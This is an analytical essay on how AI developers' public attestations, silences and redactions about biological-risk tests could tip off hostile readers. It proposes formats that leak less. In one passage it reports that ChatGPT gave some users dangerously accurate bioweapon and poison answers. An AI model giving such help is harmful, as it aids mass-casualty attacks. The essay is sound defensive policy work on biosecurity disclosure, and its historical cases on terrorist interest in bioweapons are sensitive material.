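Economists have studied the same inference in markets. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller who can prove the quality of a product may find it hard to stay silent. In an invented example of their argument, five developers have each tested a model for safety, with results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each developer can publish its true result or say nothing, and customers know that all five have a result.

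If nobody published, customers would expect every model to have the average result, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 would therefore gain by publishing. The remaining three would then average 2, so the developer with a 3 would publish too. The last two would average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 would also publish. Only the developer with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, and customers can work out its result from its silence.

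A hostile reader can follow the same steps and conclude that the silent developer has the model he wants. His inference works even if the developer had a good reason to keep quiet, such as not wanting to help him, because it depends on other developers having published reassuring results. Pressure on developers to publish such results therefore makes the remaining silences more revealing.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that this reasoning weakens when outsiders don't know whether the silent party has any information. Suppose each developer has a 50 per cent chance of having a result, and any result is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A developer with a 2 can now stay silent and hope customers think it has nothing to report. Developers with a 3, 4 or 5 end up publishing, and those with a 1 or 2 stay silent.

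Out of 100 developers, 50 are then silent because they have no result, and 20 because their result is poor. The average safety score of these 70 developers' models is (50 × 3 + 20 × 1.5)/70, or about 2.6. Staying silent therefore makes a developer's model look safer if its score is 2, but less safe if its score is 3. Silence is still a bad sign, but only a mild one, because 71 per cent of the silent developers have no result to publish.

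Outsiders know that large AI developers test new models for biological risks, so complete silence about those tests for a major release would look like the first example. They know much less about which studies a developer ran or whether it finished them, so silence about a particular study is closer to Dye's case. A developer loses the protection of that uncertainty if it announces a study of step B and never mentions it again.

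Silence is also less revealing when publication is expensive or legally risky, because developers with good results may keep quiet too. Some readers also think less carefully than these theories assume. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information. A lone novice might make the same mistake, but an analyst in a state programme presumably would not.

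### The bird flu papers of 2011

A redaction can also draw attention to what it covers. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended changes to two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The studies, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, examined whether the virus could become able to spread between mammals. The board wanted the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the government to arrange access to the full versions for scientists and health officials with a genuine need.

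The recommendation started an international argument. In January 2012 the *New York Times* ran an editorial titled "An Engineered Doomsday", and flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research that lasted about a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable system for sharing the missing parts with the right people.

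In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers that explained the results and their risks more clearly, and it changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

The proposed redaction would have revealed little about the finding, which the board was willing to publish. Its position would also have revealed little, since any specialist would have guessed that the method was the sensitive part. But the proposal created an attention hazard, because everyone who followed the dispute learned that a panel of experts considered two particular papers dangerous enough to censor. A few months later, anyone could read both papers with nothing redacted.

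The board did not cause all of the publicity. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011, and journalists were writing about it before the board announced its advice. The papers might have become famous anyway. We also can't tell from the press coverage whether anyone with hostile intentions took an interest. The case better supports a narrower point, that it is risky to announce a redaction before knowing whether it can last and how the people who need the full text will get it.

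### The size of the gap

The size of a redaction can help a reader guess the missing words. In 2004 the researchers David Naccache and Claire Whelan measured the width of a blacked-out word in a declassified White House briefing. After identifying the typeface, they ruled out most dictionary words as too long or too short. "Egyptian" seemed the most likely of the words that fit and made sense.

An attestation could be easier to reconstruct because its vocabulary is so limited. If a developer publishes the sentence "M1 gave non-specialists [blacked out] help with step B", the missing word might be "no" or "substantial", and a reader can tell which from the length of the black bar. Similarly, in a table with a row for each step, a blank cell wide enough for three digits suggests a different score from one wide enough for a single digit.

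Editors can hide the length of deleted text by replacing every deletion with a marker of one fixed length. For example, a label replaces the whole of Anthropic's missing appendix. The entry for the next appendix gives the same page number, 100, so the label takes up less than a page, and a reader cannot tell from the numbering whether the original was one page long or twenty.

Deleting something after publication is worse, because a reader who kept the earlier version can see exactly what was removed. In August 1945 the US Army released an official account of the atomic bomb project. A university press published an edition the following month that left out one sentence, about an unexpected difficulty with the reactors. A Soviet translation that otherwise followed the later edition included the missing sentence word for word. An American physicist compared the versions in 1948 and concluded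 that someone had studied the American text very closely. Developers also revise system cards after release, and anyone can compare the old and new files in seconds.

### What the law requires

A black bar shows that text has been removed. If a developer cuts text without marking the cut, the public may think the report is complete, and nobody can ask the developer to justify the cut. Recent rules differ on how much developers must disclose about what they remove.

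| Rule | Accepted reasons for withholding | What the public must be told | Access to the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years |
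| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | A similar list, which also includes the privacy of employees and customers | Nothing about individual redactions | State officials can ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law requires |
| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information | Nothing about individual removals from the public summary | The EU's AI Office receives the model report, without redactions unless national security laws require them |

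New York has since amended its law to follow California's model. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and appears to include California's duty to explain redactions. The EU code is voluntary, and it asks companies to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Europe therefore relies more than California on officials who can read the full text, and less on telling the public what kind of information is missing.

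California's approach is better for accountability, but a truthful reason can undo some of the protection that mixed motives provide. In the earlier example, a developer that withheld half of its safe findings left 60 gaps in 100 reports, 20 dangerous and 40 safe, so the reader saw a 33 per cent chance that any given gap hid a dangerous finding. Suppose the developer now has to label each gap with its reason. It labels all 20 dangerous findings and eight of the safe ones "public safety", and the other 32 safe ones "trade secrets". Of the 28 gaps labelled "public safety", 20 are dangerous, which puts the chance back at 71 per cent for those gaps. The reader also knows that every finding labelled "trade secrets" was safe.

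The law requires an explanation only as far as the reason for the redaction permits, which leaves some room to keep the labels from revealing the result. A developer could give the same general explanation for every redaction and share the specific one only with officials. But that would also let a company redact an embarrassing table and cite "public safety". If the report states its verdict openly, this conflict mostly disappears, because readers already know the finding that a label might otherwise reveal.

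### What a reviewer can add

An outside reviewer who has seen the full text can check whether the redactions are honest without making the redacted material public. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic promised that in certain circumstances outside reviewers would see its risk reports with few or no redactions and would publish their assessment. This goes further than a duty to give reasons for redactions, because the public no longer has to rely on the company's own description of what it removed.

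A reviewer who reads the withheld parts of a report is most useful when they confirm that nothing there contradicts the published verdict. If the verdict is already public, this confirmation gives a hostile reader almost nothing, but it tells customers and regulators a good deal. Saying that the redactions seemed "reasonable" is less useful, since a redaction can be reasonable on commercial grounds and still hide the main weakness of an argument. The public also needs to know whether the reviewer saw everything, because a reviewer who received a "minimally redacted" report cannot vouch for the part that remained hidden.

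Reviewers can also reveal information by omitting a statement they usually make. If a reviewer confirms in four reports that the redactions conceal nothing important and leaves that sentence out of the fifth, readers will notice and may correctly infer that the fifth report's redactions do conceal something important. Before reading a report, a reviewer who intends to comment on redactions should decide which questions the published assessment will answer, and then answer those questions in every assessment.

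## How strong is the evidence that such inferences help attackers?

A careful hostile reader could draw all the inferences described so far, but real attackers may not. A public statement helps an attacker only if he sees or hears about it, draws the inference, and changes his plan as a result, and the new plan is more likely to succeed than the old one.

The evidence on the first three links comes mostly from history, and the evidence on the fourth comes mostly from studies of AI. Nobody seems to have traced a single statement through all four links.

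### The al-Qaeda memo of 1999

In late 2001 the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that a looter had taken from al-Qaeda. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the Journal said that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic. In a later Atlantic article quoted by ArtsJournal (2004), Cullison wrote that the computer's main user had been Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy.

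On 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri sent a message about biological weapons to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atef. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce part of it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, kept voicing the worry that such weapons were simple to make from materials that were easy to get.

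This is the best historical evidence for the first three links. Al-Zawahiri noticed his enemies' public concern, inferred that the weapons were within reach, and started a small programme with Atef the following month. Attackers rarely leave a written account of their reasoning, and he had no obvious motive to mislead Atef about his. The concern he described, like an attestation, contained no technical detail.

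However, al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction before the memo, and public concern may only have turned that ambition towards biology. Bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Mowatt-Larssen, who compiled a timeline of terrorist efforts to acquire these weapons at Harvard's Belfer Center, describes al-Qaeda's pursuit as long-term, persistent and systematic.

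The memo is also better evidence about years of public alarm than about any one statement, because al-Zawahiri wrote that the concern was expressed repeatedly. Pita and Gunaratna think he may have had William Cohen in mind. As US Secretary of Defense, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that that much of a biological agent could kill half of Washington's population. A dry sentence in a system card is much less vivid and reaches far fewer people.

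Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) state in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme. That claim is too confident given Tenet's account. They also say that Japan inferred from the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against biological warfare, that Western powers considered biological weapons useful. Japan went on to develop and use them in the Second World War, but it had the resources of a state. The paper covers both cases in one sentence, so neither is a careful test of cause and effect.

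The al-Qaeda case points the other way on the fourth link. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri recognised that his group lacked the skill and recommended finding a specialist. The microbiologist he found could not get the necessary materials and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A replacement continued the work until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) argues that what US forces found in Afghanistan disproved the idea that the group's interest was theoretical or exaggerated. This is fair, but a group can be seriously interested in a weapon without being able to make it.

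Al-Zawahiri's inference was partly wrong, because the weapons were not simple for his group to make. If public figures had emphasised the difficulty as often as the danger, he might have been less keen to try. Similarly, a developer that overstates how much M1 helps could attract people whom an accurate verdict would have discouraged.

### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

A more recent report seems at first to be direct evidence about AI. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026. The Journal found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Experts who reviewed some of the conversations judged certain answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the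 users but did not notify the authorities. Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the Journal most of the questions were about poisons.

The press summaries differ on how many people got answers. Glavcom's Ukrainian article *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів* reports that ChatGPT gave instructions to hundreds of users. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that hundreds asked and only some received step-by-step guides.

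OpenAI issued several public warnings around the time of the upgrade. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some of its next models to reach its high-risk level for biology. A month later, as OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it warned that the product could aid bioweapon development (Nolan, 2025). Digital Trends notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry from the start and added safeguards.

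At least three things other than the warnings could have prompted the questions or made them more visible. The table shows how OpenAI could use its own records to tell these explanations apart.

| Possible cause | What happened in 2025 | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | OpenAI issued them in June, July and August | Questions rise within days of each warning, even when the model has not changed |
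| A better model | GPT-5 replaced earlier models | Questions rise after an upgrade, even when no warning comes with it |
| Wider use | More people may have used ChatGPT | The number of questions rises, but their share of all requests does not |
| Better monitoring | OpenAI added monitoring for two models in April and more safeguards with GPT-5 | The new filter finds just as many questions in old conversations |

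Better monitoring alone could produce a large apparent increase. Suppose 500 people ask such questions every month before and after the upgrade. If the old filter detected 20 per cent of them and the new one detects 60 per cent, the company's monthly count rises from 100 to 300.

The published accounts also give no figure for the months before the upgrade, so it isn't certain that the questions increased. The questions were certainly rare. Antena 3's *WSJ*, a detailed Romanian summary, puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion requests a day. Even a thousand dangerous questions in one day would be only one request in 2.5 million, so a slight change in who uses the service or what the company counts could greatly change the number of dangerous questions.

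The Decoder also reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. If the High rating had been attracting people and they had heard about the change, the questions should have become less common afterward. Monthly figures could show whether they did.

Even a proven link between warnings and questions would not show that the warnings had reached many attackers, because journalists, researchers and curious teenagers also respond to warnings by testing the chatbot. Antena 3 reports that users put similar questions to rival chatbots, and that people familiar with those conversations could not tell real attempts from tests of the chatbots' limits. At least one ChatGPT user seems to have been dangerous, since he asked about a poison and later said he intended to kill his parents, but nothing suggests that OpenAI's biological rating was connected to his plan.

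The evidence that armed groups use chatbots is firmer. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including for work on explosive devices. The article doesn't mention biological work. A group that uses all five chatbots presumably doesn't rely on a published assessment to choose between them.

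### The sceptics' case

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, doubt that the fourth link is strong for any reader. They reviewed four tests of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. One involved only 9 to 12 students and had no comparison group with ordinary internet access. RAND's study and OpenAI's 100-participant study both had such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish the number of participants.

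If M1 gives no real help, a statement that steers a hostile reader towards it doesn't help him either, and may waste his time. Even if M1 does help, the statement adds only the help he would not otherwise have found. Estimates of uplift are therefore closer to an upper limit on what an attestation about a model could contribute.

These studies are now old. Peppin and colleagues themselves wrote that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible" and that their findings did not extend to future models. A small study can also miss a moderate effect. Experts have underestimated the pace of progress before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 specialists predicted AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but later tests found that it already had. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit for novices on computer-based tasks, so sceptics can no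 longer say that every study with a proper comparison group has found no significant effect.

A second sceptical argument is that capable programmes already know what a statement hints at. Lewis and colleagues partly agree, arguing that if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, people can share easily discovered information widely, because those attackers probably have it or could soon find it. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may never make even an easy discovery. The argument is therefore convincing for a state programme but much weaker for a lone novice.

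The third argument is that novices still lack hands-on skill. Knowing which model to use doesn't teach someone to work in a laboratory, and a novice may not even get the most out of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it is difficult to assess how much material obstacles still hold attackers back.

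The second and third arguments are weaker for an organised group, which might be skilled enough to use a hint but not knowledgeable enough to do without it. Some specialists quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* think chatbots could be especially dangerous when used by trained scientists and other skilled people. Al-Qaeda tried to become such a group and failed, though it didn't have today's AI models.

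### Does a very large harm settle the matter?

People who favour caution can reply that even a tiny increase in the chance of success matters if an attack could kill a great many people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes dangerous AI capabilities as a low-probability but high-impact risk. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

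We can use the four links to test this reply with invented figures. Suppose a successful attack would kill a million people. The middle column below is a guess about one statement and one organised group. The other columns divide or multiply each figure in the first four rows by three.

| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group sees the statement | 7% | 20% | 60% |
| It draws the inference | 8% | 25% | 75% |
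| It changes its plan | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Rise in its chance of success | 0.3 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| Overall rise in the chance of a successful attack | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Expected deaths | 0.6 | 50 | 4,000 |

The reply is right that small probabilities don't excuse carelessness. An expected 50 deaths, or even 0.6, is far too much harm to accept for a sentence that nobody needs. If a developer can remove a detail without making the report less useful, it should do so, even though the evidence for each link is weak.

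However, the same calculation applies to withholding the sentence. If withholding it leaves defenders slightly less prepared and so raises the chance of a successful attack by 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths rises by 100, twice the middle figure for publishing. The size of the possible harm makes both mistakes worse without showing which is more likely, so it can't determine whether to publish.

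The result is also extremely sensitive to errors in these guesses. If all four figures are three times too high, or all are three times too low, the result is off by a factor of 81. The fourth figure could even be negative if the new plan is worse.

### What silence costs

Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which withholding evidence seems to have done harm. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. For that reason they withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, which left few other groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium and tested the toxin, their results contradicted the claims about its sequence and about antitoxins.

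The announcement resembled an attestation because it combined an alarming public verdict with unpublished evidence. The verdict was apparently wrong, and it took longer to correct because outsiders could not check it. A developer's verdict on M1 could be wrong in the same way. It could also be falsely reassuring, which would be worse because fewer people would have a reason to look for the mistake.

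Openness can also help defenders directly. When Australian researchers published a worrying result about a mouse virus in 2001, critics thought they should have kept it secret. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. For AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that a company may have its own reasons to tell others when a new system poses a global risk of misuse, so that they can help reduce it. It also notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. A developer can often disclose the risk without revealing those methods.

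If developers say too little, governments also have to rely on developers' word when making policy. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but legislators could not tell from that phrase alone whether the effect was real or due to chance. Private reporting could solve part of this problem, though independent scientists would still be unable to check developers' claims. CybersecAsia describes a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities to the authorities within seven days.

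Lewis and colleagues recommend comparing how much the information would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage, rather than simply choosing between openness and secrecy. They would require stronger reasons for disclosure when the worst case is a catastrophe for civilisation than when it is a smaller attack. They also advise deciding early whether to disclose, because a late attempt at secrecy can publicise what it is meant to hide, as happened in the H5N1 dispute.

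For attestations, this advice supports publishing the overall verdict and enough about the method for outsiders to judge it. Publishing a detail such as the exact step that M1 makes easier needs a stronger justification, because the developer can share it privately instead. Lewis and colleagues add that information clarifying how serious a hazard is can be very valuable, which is a good argument for measuring the effect of attestations instead of continuing to guess.

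### A study that could measure the effect safely

Nobody can ethically test whether a statement helps someone build a biological weapon. But researchers could run a randomised experiment with a harmless project, such as repairing an old radio in a computer simulation. The repair would have six hard steps, and participants could choose from five AI assistants, one of which the researchers had secretly modified to be very good at one of those steps.

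Every participant would receive a folder of twenty documents and have a limited number of hours. For one group, the folder would include an attestation that names the good assistant. A second group's version would point to the step, and a third group's would do both. A control group would get an unrelated statement of the same length. The researchers could then measure each link separately:

- whether participants open the statement
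- how they change their estimates of which assistant and step are the right ones
- what they try first
- how often they finish the repair, and how quickly

The experiment should include both novices and people who can already repair radios, because the sceptics' arguments predict different results for the two groups. It could borrow safeguards against bias from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of how language models affect novices' work in a biology laboratory. The researchers in that trial registered their plans in advance, used independent judges, and fixed their statistical analysis before learning which participants had used AI.

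A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group as

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the difference between them. To detect a rise in success from 50 to 65 per cent, the researchers would need about 174 people per group. To detect a rise of one percentage point, like the middle figure in the table of expected deaths, they would need about 40,000. The experiment could therefore give good estimates for the first three links but would miss a small effect at the fourth. It might still save everyone trouble, because if hardly anyone changed what they tried first, the fourth link would matter much less.

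The results would not transfer perfectly to real attackers. An attacker might value a hint more than a volunteer repairing a radio would, because trying the wrong assistant could expose him. The experiment also can't show whether public alarm makes someone want a weapon, which is what the al-Qaeda memo is about.

The best available evidence on that is probably in the developers' own records. An outside auditor could ask several companies to apply the same filter to conversations from before and after each public warning, and to share only daily totals. If OpenAI issued a warning without changing its model, and dangerous questions then rose on ChatGPT but not on rival chatbots, the warning would be the most likely cause. The totals would include many people who were only curious, but they would at least show whether anyone responds to such warnings.

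## Which formats give away least, and at what cost?

An author can limit how much attackers could learn from a statement, even without knowing how they respond to it. The limit depends on how many different messages the author could have sent. It comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer science that studies how much a system reveals about its secrets.

### Counting the possible messages

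Suppose M1 makes one of six steps, A to F, much easier, and a reader thinks each step is equally likely. He has a one in six chance of guessing correctly. If the developer then publishes one of two possible messages, such as "an early step" or "a late step", his chance rises to at most two in six. A statement chosen from k possible messages can multiply his chance by at most k. Computer scientists call this a leak of at most log2(k) bits, so two possible messages can leak one bit and eight can leak three.

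The proof assumes that after reading a message, the reader guesses the step that now seems most likely. The chance that he receives a particular message and then guesses correctly is at most the prior chance that the guessed step is the right one, which is at most the chance that his best guess would have been right before he read anything. Adding this up over the k possible messages gives a total chance of at most k times the chance he started with.

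*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) gives a more precise version. The largest possible leak, whatever the reader believed beforehand, is found by taking each message's highest probability under any finding, adding these probabilities, and taking log2 of the sum. The table applies this to the three developers from the first section, who differ in how readily they announce that a model crosses the threshold.

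| Developer's habit | Sum over "crosses" and "doesn't cross" | Largest possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a crossing only on strong evidence | 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85 | 0.89 bits |
| Treats doubtful cases as crossings | 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60 | 0.68 bits |
| Announces a crossing for nearly every new model | 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 | 0 bits |

This limit also covers secrets the author never thought about. Mestel gives a formula for the most a reader could learn about anything connected with the finding, and the result never exceeds the limit. If a developer overlooks an inference about its staff or its next model, the number of possible messages still restricts how much a reader can learn by making it.

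Each additional report raises the limit on how much information a developer's statements can reveal. A developer that chooses one of three levels has three possible messages in one report and nine in two, so the limit rises from 1.6 to 3.2 bits. After four quarterly reports, there are 81 possible sequences and the limit is 6.3 bits.

The total leak can grow much more slowly if the developer restricts how its statements may change. Mestel proves that in a large class of systems the leak grows either in proportion to time or only with the logarithm of time, and calls the slower kind safe. For example, a developer might publish a yes or no every quarter for two years on whether its latest model exceeds a threshold. If the answer can change freely, there are 256 possible sequences, which can leak up to 8 bits. If a "yes" is permanent, only nine are possible, because the answer can switch in any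 of the eight quarters or never. That limits the leak to about 3.2 bits, but the developer can no longer announce that a later model has fallen back below the threshold.

Timing and silence count as messages because readers can see them. If a developer publishes a yes/no verdict on a date it announced before the test, two messages are possible. If it may publish on any of ten working days or not at all, 21 are possible, and the most a reader could learn rises from 1 bit to 4.4. In practice, most of the extra bits would reveal nothing about the test, since the date may depend on lawyers and holidays. But a reader who knows that alarming results take longer to review can learn from a delay, which the developer can prevent by fixing the date in advance.

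### When one bit is the harmful one

The number of possible messages limits how much a statement can leak, but doesn't measure how useful the leak is. Whether a test took more than a month and whether M1 makes step B easier are both yes/no questions, so each answer can leak one bit, but only the second answer would interest an attacker.

Computer scientists use gain functions, which give the attacker a payoff for each action he might take in each possible state of the world. According to *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018), these functions can describe an attacker who benefits from guessing part of a secret, has several tries, or is penalized for a wrong guess. The penalty matters for a group that might waste a year or expose itself by working on the wrong step.

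Suppose a group thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that M1 would make its project feasible. Success would be worth 1 to the group, failure 0, and an alternative plan 0.2. Starting the project has an expected value of 0.1, so the group chooses the alternative. Then the developer truthfully publishes whether M1 helps. The group will start the project after a "yes" and keep to the alternative after a "no", which is worth

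0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

The verdict therefore makes the group 1.4 times better off on average, which is a gain-weighted leak of about half a bit. Mestel cites a proof, known as the "miracle" theorem, that the number of possible messages limits this kind of leak, whatever the payoffs. With two possible messages, an attacker can become at most twice as well off on average.

However, that average includes the nine cases in ten where the answer is "no". If the answer is "yes", the group's expected payoff rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1. Mestel describes a similar problem with an older measure of leakage, which made a system look largely secure even if it revealed its whole secret one time in eight. A developer that was vague in seven reports and named the step in the eighth would also look good on that measure. An author has to consider the most alarming message separately, even if only two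 messages are possible and that one is unlikely to be needed.

### Eight formats compared

The table compares eight ways of publishing an alarming finding about M1. The middle columns rate how much each format could help a hostile reader choose a model, find the step that AI makes easier, combine the statement with others, or draw conclusions from what it leaves out. The ratings are judgements and assume that the reader knows the author's usual practice.

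| Format | Model | Step | Combination | Gaps | Use to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | None | None | None | Large, if readers expected one | None |
| Notice that a review took place | Small | Small, if the notice gives a purpose | Small | Large, if findings usually follow | Very small |
| Yes/no verdict | Large | None, unless the threshold covers only one step | Medium | Small | Medium |
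| Level on a scale | Large | None, unless a level covers only one step | Medium, since levels can show a trend | Small | Fairly large |
| Fixed template, completed the same way whatever the finding | Large | Small, if results by step never appear | Medium | None, if every report follows it | Large |
| One statement about several models | Small after a "yes", large after a "no" | As for a yes/no verdict | Medium, since later reports can separate the models | Small | Small |
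| Delayed release | None at first, then as much as the text reveals | None at first, then as much as the text reveals | As large as the final text allows | Large, if the delay depends on the finding | Large, but late |
| Full detail for vetted readers only | None, unless someone leaks it | None, unless someone leaks it | Small, but others may notice what vetted readers do | Small, if every model gets the same treatment | Indirect |

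A pooled statement about several models gives away less about each one when at least one crosses a threshold than when none does. If a reader thinks that each of five models independently has a 20 per cent chance of crossing, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. After reading "at least one of the five crosses", the reader gives each model a probability of 0.20/0.67, or 30 per cent. After reading "none of the five crosses", the reader learns as much as from five separate verdicts. Leaving models unnamed also has the drawbacks described earlier.

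Delaying a report is most useful when the developer can repair the model in the meantime, and least useful when the finding will be out of date before anyone reads it. The length of the delay can itself leak information if the developer chooses it separately for each report. For example, choosing a whole number of months from one to twelve can reveal up to 3.6 bits.

Restricting the full report to vetted readers protects it less as the number of readers grows. If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 5 per cent with five readers and 33 per cent with 40. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also points out that documents a developer shares with evaluators may become subject to compelled legal disclosure.

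### Who controls the published text?

The same paper describes its four levels of disclosure in more detail. It is about reviewers who work inside a company and examine how the company uses its own models, but the levels apply equally well to biology. In a bare notice, the evaluator publishes the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates. A summary report adds the main findings, the evaluator's access and the limitations, and a detailed report also explains the methods and evidence.

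A notice saying only that a review took place is unlikely to expose anything sensitive, but the paper warns that it could create a false sense of security if people assume the developer passed. Some reviews follow a serious incident, so a notice of an unscheduled review also unintentionally suggests that something went wrong. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. With regular reports, the date of an ordinary one would not suggest an incident.

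A contract could include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings but still requires the evaluator to disclose the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade a reluctant developer to take part. But readers who know about the clause can infer from a notice without findings that the developer probably didn't like the results. The public then has a reason to worry but no evidence to help it judge how worried to be.

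The paper recommends instead that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers have narrow rights to redact. It cites a proposal from Amodei that would let Anthropic remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the redacted material affected the conclusions.

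These rules make redactions harder to misuse, but like California's labels, they also narrow the possible reasons for a redaction, because a hostile reader knows it wasn't made just to avoid embarrassment.

Existing practice falls short of the proposal in some ways. When the evaluator METR and Redwood Research investigated agents at OpenAI in 2026, the agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation. The four developers covered in METR's broader report couldn't veto publication, but the report doesn't mark every place where supporting context is missing.

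### What a report needs to be interpretable

A format that gives away little is no use if the public can't interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 details that readers may need to know about a biological or chemical benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). Some of these details would help a hostile reader much more than others.

| What the standard asks for | How it helps the public | What it could give away |
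|---|---|---|
| The kind of attacker and misuse in question | Shows whether the test is relevant | What the developer is worried about |
| Scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out | Makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result | Very little |
| A sample question and answer | Shows how hard the test is | The skill or step being tested |
| The exact version and its active safeguards | Shows whether the result applies to the released product | Which model helps, and under what conditions |
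| How the evaluators got the model to perform well | Shows whether they tried hard enough | Methods that an attacker could copy |
| Average or best scores, with their uncertainty | Shows how reliable the result is | How consistently the model helps |
| Human scores on the same test | Gives the model's score a meaning | Whether the model could replace a specialist |
| Time allowed for interpreting results, and any disagreements | Shows how far to trust the verdict | Very little |

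The standard advises developers to omit hazardous details from the public report, share them with an independent party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Developers lose no marks for doing this. For example, they can leave out methods of bypassing a model's safeguards if at least one outside body has seen them.

The standard recommends publishing sample questions with their sensitive parts removed. In an invented example, labels replace the dangerous terms and give the number of missing laboratory steps and their approximate length. These details help readers judge the question's difficulty, but they also show how much is missing. A developer could instead convey the difficulty by publishing the percentage of experts who answered correctly.

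*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would prove the developer's conclusions wrong.

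Concern about hazards may partly explain the first two omissions, but it is a poor excuse for the third. A developer can state which result would change its mind without naming a dangerous method or even a sensitive step. So some of the missing information could be added to these reports with almost no risk to security.

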